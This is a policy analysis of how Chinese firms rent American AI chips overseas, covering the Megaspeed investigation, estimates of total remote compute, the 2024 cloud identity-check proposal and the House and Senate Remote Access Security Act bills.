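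A person close to Alibaba confirmed to Bloomberg that the 2024 agreement let Megaspeed rent AI computing to Alibaba. If the chips stayed in Malaysia and Megaspeed was not a Chinese company, the arrangement was probably lawful for ordinary commercial work.

Some of the chips are suspected of having been moved elsewhere. Bloomberg's reporting, as Epoch AI reads it, suggests that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centers hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported. In late November 2026, Bloomberg also reported that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data center with links to Alice Huang. That would be strong evidence that someone smuggled chips, but it would not prove that Megaspeed supplied them.

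Megaspeed's ownership could matter even if every chip is accounted for. If investigators found that Swiftdata has a Chinese parent, Nvidia hardware sold to Megaspeed might have required licenses under the headquarters test even if none of it left Malaysia. The Commerce and Justice Departments have said only that they are investigating potential export control violations.

The Commerce and Justice Departments gave a timeline of their investigation in a joint statement on November 16, 2026, quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Commerce began investigating in 2024 and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents and Singapore law enforcement inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in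 a criminal investigation.

BIS added Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to the Entity List seventeen months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce was too slow. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China.

BIS based the listing on a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. BIS did not say that any diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes. It can list a company on much weaker evidence than prosecutors need for a conviction. The listing makes it very hard for Megaspeed to get American hardware and spare parts, but does not directly bar it from renting out the chips it already has.

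Singapore's police said in October 2025 that they were separately investigating "suspected breaches of our domestic laws". In November 2026 the government confirmed that the inquiry concerned "potential false declarations" about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so it could prosecute Megaspeed for lying about a shipment but not simply for breaking a US license requirement.

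Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it cooperated with the American inspections. It has hired a US law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could be very useful because investigators could compare the chips' serial numbers with Nvidia's sales records, although Megaspeed is paying for the count. Alibaba says that Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and that it will challenge the listing.

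Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over his relationship with Alice Huang and got his job back less than two weeks later. At a Senate hearing on December 3, he testified that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (December 2026). Jensen Huang disputes allegations that Alice Huang is a Chinese intelligence asset. Singapore's home affairs ministry has denied reports that it investigated her over links to Chinese intelligence. As of early December, the American and Singaporean investigations of Megaspeed were still open.

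### Estimates of the total

Several researchers have estimated how much computing Chinese companies rent in total. Their figures come from models that depend heavily on guesses about undisclosed deals.

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the first half of 2026, Aqib Zakaria estimated that Chinese companies could use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents remotely, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. He assigned a range of possible sizes to each known project and to groups of data centers in different regions, then added a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. He used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws values from these ranges to produce a spread of totals. The Oracle cluster in Johor was the largest source of uncertainty.

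Zakaria made separate estimates for chips inside China:

| Source of computing | Central estimate, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Remote access | 1,026,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |

By this count, remote access made up about 36% of China's computing power. If the other three figures are right, the range for remote access means its share was between a quarter and a half.

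Published chip counts account for very little of the estimate for remote access. ChinaTalk treats a B200 as about 2.5 H100s, so Tencent's deal in Japan and ByteDance's in Norway together come to about 42,500 H100-equivalents, or 4% of the estimate. Most of the rest must come from large clusters of uncertain size and from the multiplier.

King instead estimated upper and lower limits on how much computing power Chinese companies rent. She started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, then subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that do not run clouds, and the computing set aside for American AI labs. That left about 9 million available to rent. This upper limit is not a realistic estimate, since Chinese companies would have to be renting nearly every available chip in the world. Her lower limit, 670,000, comes from deals in press reports and similar public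 sources. King thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower limit if the reports are accurate.

King's lower figure falls within ChinaTalk's range, which is mildly reassuring. But both estimates draw on many of the same press reports, so an error in the reporting could affect both. Epoch AI's totals for China in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* exclude smuggled chips and rented offshore computing, so a comparison based on ownership alone can make China look much further behind than it is.

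### How much training was on rented chips?

Nobody outside the companies can say what share of Chinese developers' training took place on rented chips. The number of chips rented is uncertain, and even an exact count would not show how much they were used for training models rather than for answering users.

The rented computing is probably useful for large-scale training, although Zakaria doubted this because of the delay in sending data between China and overseas data centers. During training, most of the time-sensitive traffic passes between chips in the same building. A developer can send the data and code ahead of time and download the model at the end. The Financial Times report also contradicts Zakaria, since it describes Alibaba and ByteDance training models abroad. A reader of the ChinaTalk article suggested that Chinese rules against sending user data overseas were a bigger obstacle,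 which seems more plausible.

In the demand-side companion to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimated how much computing power China needs for training, though the range of possibilities is wide. He started from the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed for training its V3 model, raised this by half because he suspected underreporting, and then estimated how many training runs other Chinese developers carried out. This gave 298 million H100-hours a year for the whole country. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilization, each chip provides 2,336 hours, so China would need about 128,000 H100-equivalents for training.

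Zakaria's estimate for remote access is eight times that. On these numbers, Chinese developers could have done all their training on rented chips and still used most of the rented capacity for other work. They could also have done all of it on chips inside China, where the estimated supply is larger still. Corvino's figure may be too low, but unless it is too low by a very large factor, the totals alone cannot establish where the training was done.

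Alibaba and ByteDance have trained some of their latest models abroad. Moonshot appears to depend on overseas computing, since people familiar with its plans expect much longer gaps between its major models if it loses access. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, the company approached those data centers mainly to rent chips for running models, though it also asked about training clusters.

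The cloud companies could narrow the uncertainty, but none of the four major American providers would tell ChinaTalk what share of their computing served companies headquartered in China.

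## The 2024 proposal to make cloud providers identify foreign customers

On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who might be training powerful AI models. The rule would not have stopped a provider from renting chips to an ordinary Chinese company, and it never took effect.

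BIS wrote the proposal under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) rather than export control law. IEEPA lets the president regulate many dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency, so Commerce did not have to argue that renting a chip was an export.

### Two executive orders

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which was aimed at foreign hackers, on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. As BIS explained in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), these hackers rent American servers, use them for an attack and quickly move to new ones. Some buy through foreign resellers that may not record who their customers are. The order required Commerce to propose identity checks and allowed it to restrict foreign hackers' accounts. Commerce asked for ideas in September 2021 and received 21 comments.

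President Biden added AI with Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, directing Commerce to propose that providers report foreign customers who train certain large models and that their foreign resellers also verify customers' identities. In one of the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), Biden presented the order as a further step under the national emergency declared in 2015 over cyberattacks. This probably explains why the AI part of the proposal covered models useful for "malicious cyber-enabled activity", while the chip controls addressed military power more broadly.

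### Who would have had to comply

The proposal covered infrastructure as a service, which it defined as any service that provides processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources and lets customers run software that is "not predefined". The full text is in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The definition included free trials, shared machines and whole servers leased to one customer. BIS said it also covered content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors. A model API would probably not have qualified, because the customer sends prompts to a program the provider has chosen.

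The proposal defined a US provider as any "United States person" offering such a service. This included an American company's foreign branches but not its foreign subsidiaries. Commerce left subsidiaries out after commenters argued in 2021 that covering them would go beyond the first order. A foreign reseller was a foreign person who had an account with a US provider and sold the service to others.

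The proposal covered US cloud providers and their foreign resellers, and a Malaysian company renting out its own Nvidia chips was neither. It therefore probably would not have applied to Megaspeed's rentals to Alibaba or Nscale's to ByteDance. It was much better suited to a server in Virginia, where export controls were least useful.

The proposal would also have applied the same checks to customers in allied and adversary countries, such as a British university and a laboratory in Beijing.

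### Identity checks

Each provider would have needed a written Customer Identification Program suited to its size and risks. It would first have had to determine whether the customer and all its "beneficial owners" were US persons. A beneficial owner was an individual who exercised substantial control over the customer or owned at least 25% of it. If they were all US persons, the provider would have had nothing more to do.

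Otherwise it had to collect the following from the foreign customer or owner before opening an account:

- legal name, address and the places from which the customer would use the service
- for a company, the jurisdiction of its incorporation and the names of its beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet
- email address and telephone number
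- the internet addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each access

The provider would then have to verify this information, with documents or by other means, until it had a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. It would also have to set out in its program when it would refuse, restrict or close an account it could not verify. It would have to keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used. Commerce did not ask for national identification numbers because earlier comments had persuaded it that checking them would be too burdensome.

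The list did not include the location of the headquarters of a customer's ultimate parent company, although the chip rules depend on it. If Alibaba's subsidiary Apex had opened an account, the provider would have recorded a Singapore company and the individuals who controlled it, but might not have learned that the company belonged to Alibaba.

### Certification and exemptions

The proposal would have required each provider to certify to Commerce every year that its program was up to date. On the certification form, the provider would report its number of customers, its foreign resellers and the tools it used to detect hacking and large training runs. It would also report how many foreign accounts it had not verified and the date it would shut each one down. It would file the same form for every foreign reseller, and would have 30 days to drop a reseller that it knew had not fixed its problems.

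A provider could avoid the identity checks by setting up a program to detect and stop abuse of its services. Commerce would decide whether the program was good enough, considering whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and shared threat data with other companies. The Institute for Security and Technology saw more promise in this option than in identity checks (*IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation*, 2024). But it wanted Commerce to specify the minimum contents of such a program and to give providers due process before revoking an exemption. The draft let Commerce revoke an exemption at any time. An exempt provider would still have to report AI training.

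Civil penalties could reach $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A willful violation could bring a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison.

### Cutting off a customer or a country

The first executive order also let the Secretary of Commerce take two "special measures". If a significant number of people in a foreign country were obtaining or reselling American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, the Secretary could prohibit or set conditions on accounts for foreign persons there. The Secretary could do the same for a particular foreign person with a pattern of such activity.

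The Secretary first had to consult other departments, consider the harm to American providers and legitimate business, and publish the reasons. A measure would lapse after 365 days unless extended. BIS's explanation and its draft regulation did not match on timing. According to the explanation, a determination would take effect 30 days after publication, but the regulation gave providers at least 180 days before they had to act.

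Malicious cyber activity meant unauthorized attempts to compromise computers, networks or the information on them. Training a large model does not fit that definition, so Commerce could not have used a special measure against a Chinese developer simply for training one. It could have reviewed the transaction under its separate powers over the technology supply chain, which do deal with foreign adversaries. But the proposal did not ban Chinese companies from training models or require a license for it.

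### Reporting AI training

A provider had to file a report when it had "knowledge" of a transaction by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a covered model. As in the export regulations, knowledge included awareness of a high probability. Four examples in the draft show how broad this requirement was. In one, an American company invests in a foreign one, pays partly in cloud credits, and has reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train such a model. In another, a training run that starts below the threshold becomes reportable when the provider learns that the model will be more capable than planned.

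The covered models were large AI models "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Under the first part of the definition, a model had to meet the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" or have other "technical parameters of concern". A dual-use foundation model was a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well at dangerous tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Under this part, a model also needed capabilities that could aid or automate some aspect of malicious cyber activity. BIS's examples included finding software vulnerabilities and spreading disinformation. In practice, a provider would have relied on the last sentence of the definition, which covered any model that met technical conditions Commerce would publish later.

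Commerce left those conditions open because the technology was developing fast and the second executive order required it to update them as necessary. It said they might include a threshold for the amount of computing used in training. Issuing the conditions as "interpretive rules" would let Commerce change them without the usual public comment period, but companies had to comment on the reporting duty without knowing which models it would cover.

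BSA (2024), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, wanted Commerce to use the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from Executive Order 14110. That is about 16 times the 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations needed to train the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. DeepSeek's V3 would also have fallen below the threshold. Even on H100s running at their full 8-bit speed, the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed would amount to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. BSA acknowledged that a computing threshold would miss powerful smaller models, but preferred it because providers could at least apply it.

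### An order for 30,000 chips

Suppose the rule is in force with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A developer in Shanghai wants to rent 30,000 H100s in Virginia for 120 days from a reseller in Singapore, which buys the service from an American cloud company.

The reseller collects the developer's details, including the names of its beneficial owners, and verifies them before opening the account. The American company does not have to repeat the check, but it must make sure the reseller has a program that meets the rule.

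The developer explains that it wants to train a language model and expects the chips to average 40% of their rated speed. At 989.5 trillion operations per second for each chip, the training run will use:

30,000 × 0.4 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 120 × 86,400 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

This is over the threshold. If the parties sign the contract on March 1, the reseller must report to the American company by March 16, and the American company must file the report with Commerce by March 31. The report must identify the developer and its owners and describe how the developer is paying. It must also include the expected number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the measures that protect the finished model's weights from theft. Finally, it must list any incidents in the previous four years in which someone gained unauthorized access to model weights or source code.

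Commerce can then ask follow-up questions, which the American company must answer within 15 days. Meanwhile the developer can start training, because the rule has no waiting period and does not require approval.

If the developer had claimed to be running weather simulations, the reseller would have had to report the order only if it knew, or had good reason to suspect, that the claim was false. Whether a provider can detect a false claim from the outside is a separate technical problem. If the developer had rented 30,000 chips from a Malaysian company that owned them, no one would have had to report the order.

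### What the commenters objected to

The comment period closed on April 29, 2024. Commerce had already answered some of the objections in its replies to the 2021 comments, but without a final rule it never had to formally answer the new comments.

Commerce estimated that the rule would cost industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because Commerce did not know how many companies it was regulating. It counted 25 providers for its low estimate and 1,837 for its high estimate, which included every telecommunications reseller in the country, though it conceded that most of them probably did not resell cloud services. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents web hosts and smaller cloud companies, noted that the census category for computing infrastructure and web hosting contained more than 17,000 firms. If each paid about $93,000, the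 average in Commerce's high estimate, the total would be roughly $1.6 billion a year. Many would pay less because they are tiny or would not be covered, but the coalition had good reason to distrust the official range.

Its other cost comparison is weaker. Commerce expected each identity check to take 20 minutes, which the coalition put at $39. The coalition cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on a single customer review. Banks have to investigate much more than a customer's identity, including where the money comes from, so their costs are a poor guide to what a cloud company would pay. Commerce's arithmetic was not always reliable either. It put the government's own annual cost at $409,200, but the inputs it listed (500 notifications, with two employees each spending ten hours on every notification at $102.30 an hour) come to more than $1 million.

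Some privacy objections concerned American customers. BIS said providers would not have to verify the identity of US persons, but the draft regulation required them to use "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of anyone who claimed to be one. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a nonprofit that works on digital privacy, noted that foreigners can get American driver's licenses, so a cautious provider would ask Americans for passports or green cards. It wanted providers to destroy these documents promptly after checking them. It also warned that storing foreign customers' records for two years would attract the hackers the rule was meant to stop. Commerce thought investigators needed the two years, while BSA proposed a maximum of 90 days.

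The AI training reports had a more serious legal problem. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that offer computing services to the public from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant. Salgado and Litt (2024) argued in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* that the proposal conflicted with this law. Robert Litt had been the top lawyer for the US intelligence agencies, and Richard Salgado had run Google's law enforcement and information security work. The Center for Democracy & Technology agreed, and added that the general emergency powers in IEEPA could not override a specific statute.

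This objection was hard to answer because the reports would have included names, addresses and payment details, which the act protects, and Commerce would have received them routinely without suspecting the customer of anything. The objection did not apply to the identity checks, because a provider can lawfully collect and keep identity records. Investigators could then have obtained them with a subpoena. BSA suggested keeping the reporting requirement but making foreign customers report their own training runs to the government. Providers would only confirm that a customer had done so.

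BSA also expected American companies to lose foreign customers, who could open accounts with European or Asian providers that asked fewer questions. It wanted customers to have access while the provider checked their identity. The draft already allowed restricted use during verification, although elsewhere it required providers to verify customers before opening an account. Commerce promised to consider competitive harm before imposing a special measure, but it offered no comparable protection against the burden of routine identity checks. It is hard to say how many customers would have left. A small business has far more alternatives for hosting a website than a developer has for obtaining tens of thousands of advanced chips.

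Nearly all the industry comments complained about the definition of a covered model. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition feared that providers would have to report every foreign customer working on any AI model, since even a simple text generator "could" help someone write scam emails. In *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence and Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024), Morrison Foerster read the definition as potentially covering all sufficiently large models. Commerce could have fixed most of this by publishing a threshold, but the coalition argued that the department would have to take public comments first, since companies would face penalties for ignoring the threshold. The coalition also wanted providers to be able to rely on what customers told them about their models.

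Finally, some commenters doubted that identity checks would work at all. The coalition quoted a 2023 report by the president's telecommunications security advisers, who concluded that such checks were unlikely to reduce foreign abuse of American infrastructure. That is strong evidence about hackers, who can do a lot of damage with a cheap server and a stolen identity. It is weaker evidence about AI developers, because someone who rents thousands of chips for months has to negotiate a contract and pay a very large bill, which makes it harder to stay anonymous. BSA, which criticized most of the proposal, accepted that "know your customer" checks could be useful if they focused on the most capable models.

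### After Executive Order 14110

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal that March, and Commerce does not appear to have adopted or formally withdrawn it since.

The revocation removed only part of the rule's legal basis. In March 2026, Trump extended the national emergency over cyberattacks for another year, and his notice in the Federal Register (2026) still listed Executive Order 13984 among the steps taken under it. The emergency will lapse on April 1, 2027, unless the president renews it.

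| Part of the proposal | Executive order behind it | Status of that order |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks by US providers | 13984 | In force |
| Special measures against customers or countries | 13984 | In force |
| Identity checks by foreign resellers | 14110 | Revoked |
| Reports on AI training | 14110 | Revoked |

Commerce could therefore still require American providers to identify their foreign customers, though after so long it would probably seek new public comments first. It has a weaker basis for regulating resellers. The 2021 order mentions people who sublease cloud services, but the explicit instruction to make foreign resellers run their own checks came from the revoked order. Commerce would most likely need a new order from the president or a law from Congress to require the AI training reports, and it would still have to deal with the Stored Communications Act.

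BSA had advised Commerce in 2024 to carry out the two orders separately, because one was about hackers and the other was mostly about legitimate customers. If Commerce had done so, it would still have had a complete proposal on identity checks after the revocation.

### The Cloud Security Act

On June 26, 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, introduced a much narrower bill, the Cloud Security Act. According to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole in Advanced AI Chip Export Controls* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026), it would let cloud providers voluntarily tell Commerce when they suspect that a customer associated with a US adversary is misusing their services. The sponsors say that current law generally prohibits providers from disclosing customers' content or records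 to the government, so a company that reports a suspicious customer takes a legal risk. Critics of the 2024 proposal had identified much the same problem, which the bill would solve by changing the statute.

In a statement that Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) also carried, Moolenaar said the bill would "require" cloud platforms to protect their products by verifying the identity of their users. That sounds like the 2024 proposal, and it is hard to reconcile with the description from Gottheimer's office, which says the bill permits voluntary reports.

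If reporting is voluntary, the bill would cost providers almost nothing and spare ordinary customers the paperwork, but it would rely on providers to report customers who may be paying them hundreds of millions of dollars. As Gottheimer's office describes it, the bill would not require providers to ask who owns a customer, and those that never ask will have little to report.

It is also unclear what a provider should report. Gottheimer and Moolenaar regarded rentals to Chinese companies as a way around the chip controls, but most commercial rentals were lawful when they introduced the bill, so a provider could reasonably have concluded that it had nothing to report. The bill would be most useful when a provider suspects something illegal, such as work for Chinese military intelligence. Commerce could then learn of the customer without already knowing enough to send a subpoena.

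## The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power to require licenses for remote access to American technology. The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. Senators had introduced a narrower version in December 2025. By early December 2026, the Senate had not voted on either bill.

If the bill became law, BIS would have to write rules on which items, customers and uses need a license before the law stopped anyone from renting a chip.

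### How the House bill would change ECRA

The House bill, H.R. 2683, would add remote access by foreign persons to the activities ECRA controls, which already include exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It would also add remote access to ECRA's sections on licensing, penalties and enforcement. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) contains the bill's full text and the floor debate.

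The bill would keep the current definition of "export", so BIS could require a license for renting out AI chips without requiring one for other online services.

Under the House bill, remote access happens when all of these conditions hold:

- a foreign person gets access to an item under US jurisdiction
- the access is through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service
- the person is somewhere other than where the item is
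- the access is purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent
- the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy

BIS generally takes "under US jurisdiction" to mean anything subject to the EAR, according to Latham & Watkins. That includes everything in the United States, American-made items anywhere, and some foreign-made items that rely on enough American content or technology. An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan can therefore qualify even in a Malaysian data center.

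The negligence condition is harder to apply. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) interprets it as requiring a minimum level of knowledge that someone is using the item remotely. A company that rents a cluster of Nvidia chips by name clearly has that knowledge, but someone who uses a translation website may have no reason to think about the hardware behind it. The bill adds that the negligence wording does not lower the state of mind that prosecutors must prove in a criminal case.

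The finding of serious risk is part of the bill's definition of "remote access", so until the Secretary makes it, BIS cannot require a license under the bill for logging in to a server abroad. But the standard is low, because the Secretary needs to conclude only that use of the item "could" pose a serious risk, and the bill lists no factors to consider. The bill also does not specify whether the finding must concern a type of chip, a type of use or a particular customer. BIS could probably make one finding for all chips above a performance threshold, since it has argued for years that such chips help China develop weapons and surveillance systems.

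Commerce would have to tell the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees about any rules it planned, the risk they addressed, and their likely effect on the economy. The committees could not veto the rules.

The bill names no countries or chips and sets no deadline for a rule. It leaves the finding of serious risk to the Secretary, who could decline to make it if he or she did not want to restrict rentals. Supporters have sometimes described the bill as stronger than this. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from a group that lobbies for a tougher line on China, concludes that adversaries "can no longer reach" controlled technology, as if the bill were already a ban. Representative Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, said it "demands that the administration act".

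### Earlier versions

The House passed a similar bill, H.R. 8152, in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The text on GovInfo covered only items on the Commerce Control List, BIS's list of goods, software and technology that have their own classification codes. It applied when a foreign person used an item's functions in a way that "may pose a serious risk", and it gave examples. According to Latham & Watkins, the bill also covered remote access to quantum computers.

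Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a new version, H.R. 2683, in April 2025. As introduced, it was far broader than the 2024 bill. According to Bill Sponsor's *Remote Access Security Act*, the new bill covered any item under US jurisdiction, required no finding of risk and let the Secretary add "any other form of access" by regulation. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0 that month. By the time of the House vote, the text no longer had the catch-all and included the finding of serious risk and the wording about negligence.

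### Where the Senate bill is narrower

Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), S. 3519, on December 17, 2025, with Tom Cotton and Chris Coons. This version would amend the same parts of ECRA but is narrower on nearly every point.

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to the EAR | Items on the Commerce Control List |
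| Users | Any foreign person | "Foreign persons of concern" |
| User's location | Anywhere except where the item is | The same, but also outside the United States |
| Type of service | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service |
| Risk | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Duration | No end date | 10 years |

The difference in items matters little for AI chips, which are on the control list, but more for software and models, because many items are subject to the EAR without being on the list. BIS removed its classification for model weights in November 2026, so closed models no longer have their own listing.

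The Senate bill's term "foreign persons of concern" covers the governments of China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea, as well as companies that are located or headquartered in those places or whose ultimate parent is. It would therefore cover Apex and Spring, the Singapore subsidiaries that rented chips for Alibaba and ByteDance. The term also covers any "person subject to the jurisdiction" of one of those governments, which is much less clear. A Chinese citizen who works for a French company in Paris is subject to Chinese law for some purposes, and the bill doesn't settle whether that is enough to be covered.

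The House bill covers any foreign person, so BIS could use it to require a license for a customer in Belarus, which the Senate's list omits, or for a British university. At least one supporter seems to have overlooked this. Representative Baumgartner of Washington told the House during the floor debate that the bill applied to foreign persons of concern from the four countries. That describes the Senate bill, and his explanation closely follows the press release announcing it, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025).

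The Senate bill does not apply when the California office of a Chinese company logs in to a server in Virginia, because the user is inside the United States. The House bill does not fully close this gap, because a subsidiary incorporated in California is a US person under ECRA, although an engineer who works there on a temporary visa is a foreign person.

The Senate's version of the risk finding could cause the most trouble for BIS. The Secretary must determine that use of the item "has demonstrated" a serious risk through software. The bill gives examples:

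- training a model that makes it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction, automates cyberattacks or evades human control through deception
- using tools designed mainly for offensive cyber operations
- conducting surveillance designed mainly to undermine human rights

The examples follow the words "such as", so others could count. But a company could argue that "has demonstrated" requires evidence of a past event, and that no such evidence exists for its own translation model. McCormick's office describes a looser test, in which Commerce could require a license after determining that remote access "is a risk". If the sponsors want that test, the House wording expresses it better.

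The Senate bill also gives companies more protection. The power would expire after ten years. Within one year, Commerce would have to hold a public roundtable with industry and then publish a report on how to lower compliance costs, protect the privacy of license applicants and speed up licensing. Before writing any rules, it would have to brief Congress on how those rules might affect the competitiveness of American cloud companies.

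### The Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure

The Senate bill takes its definition of cloud infrastructure from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that divides cloud services into three kinds. The bill covers only infrastructure as a service, the rental of raw computing. It excludes platform as a service, in which customers run their own programs with tools the provider supports, while the provider manages the operating system and the machines. It also excludes software as a service, in which customers use the provider's finished program.

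The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, supports the bill but considers this definition too narrow. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* points out that a company barred from renting bare machines could train the same model on a managed platform, possibly using identical chips. Only the division of labor between customer and provider would change.

IAPS sets out two choices for Congress. The first is whether the bill should cover only AI chips and the computers that contain them, everything on the Commerce Control List, or everything subject to the EAR. The second is whether it should cover cloud infrastructure alone, infrastructure and platforms, or finished software as well. The House bill takes the broadest option on both. IAPS recommends keeping the Senate's limit to the control list but adding platforms. Its proposed wording would also cover machine learning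 services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model.

That would probably fix the problem with managed training, but the word "operate" could cover more than IAPS intends. A customer that picks a published model from a provider's menu and pays for dedicated chips to run it is arguably operating the model. It is less clear whether someone who sends prompts to a closed model through an API is also operating it. IAPS treats access to hosted models as a separate choice for Congress, so the wording should make clear whether it covers that access.

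Congress could also combine a short list of items with a broad definition of services. A bill that covered only AI chips and the computers that contain them, but applied to every kind of cloud service, would let BIS regulate managed training and hosted models without giving it power over an accounting program on an ordinary server. This limit would exclude less ordinary software as more of it comes with AI features that run on advanced chips. Still, this approach fits the sponsors' stated purpose better than either bill, since their speeches and press releases are mostly about AI chips.

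### Four cases

Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to train or use a large model. Suppose also that the Secretary has made the finding of serious risk and BIS has written the broadest rule the statute permits.

| What the company does | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Rents chips in Virginia | Covered | Covered |
| Rents chips in Malaysia | Covered | Covered |
| Uses a managed training service | Covered | Probably not covered |
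| Sends a query to a hosted model | Probably covered | Not covered |

The bill would make the biggest difference for the server in Virginia, because BIS has no shipment to regulate there. Under either version, BIS could require the American provider to get a license before renting the server to the Shanghai company, even for ordinary commercial work.

BIS already has another method in Malaysia, its November 2026 rule on overseas data centers, which it issued without waiting for Congress. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive. The bill would let BIS regulate the rental of chips itself. Each new use over the network could then need a license, so it would matter less when the chips arrived in Malaysia or what their seller knew at the time.

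The act would be harder to enforce against a company in Malaysia than against one in Virginia. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that BIS could bring cases against non-US parties, but a Malaysian company with no American assets might ignore a fine. It would have more reason to fear being put on the Entity List, which could cut off the American hardware and spare parts it needs.

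Both bills also count access as remote only if the user is in a different location from the item. If the Shanghai company sent its engineers to work inside the Malaysian data center, they would not be using the chips remotely. Neither bill specifies whether "location" means a building, a city or a country, so it is less clear whether engineers in an office across the road would be.

With a managed training service, the company uploads its data and a training program, and the provider's software assigns the chips and returns a trained model. The House bill covers access through any network connection, so it doesn't matter whether the service is labeled a platform or infrastructure. Under the Senate bill, the provider could argue that it sells a platform, not infrastructure. That argument would be weaker if customers could run almost any code, because the service would then look much more like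 renting a machine.

The House bill is hardest to apply to an API query, because the customer uses the chip and the model over a network but never controls the chip or receives the model. According to IAPS, the bill's text appears to cover software as a service, which Baker McKenzie also gives as an example of remote access. The customer could argue that sending a question to a program is not "access" to the chip that runs it. The 2024 bill would have made this argument harder because it referred to using an item's functions.

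The Senate bill would not restrict queries to a hosted model, since a hosted model is a finished service. A Chinese developer that lost access to rented chips could still distill an American model through the model's API. IAPS sees a possible advantage in addressing hosted models in the bill, because Congress could limit what BIS may control and reduce the government's reliance on other legal powers that fit AI models poorly.

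### The case for the bill

The sponsors argue that a restriction on buying chips makes little sense if the same customer can rent them. Representative Bill Huizenga said during the House debate, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." Lawler complained that the Chinese Communist Party "can access our tech through the cloud". Wyden described remote access as a way to "end-run export bans".

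Amo had a more partisan reason, which was to send President Trump a message. He argued that Trump had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule without replacing it, and that there were no clear safeguards against remote use of American chips. His complaint was reasonable in January 2026, but the November rule has since addressed part of it.

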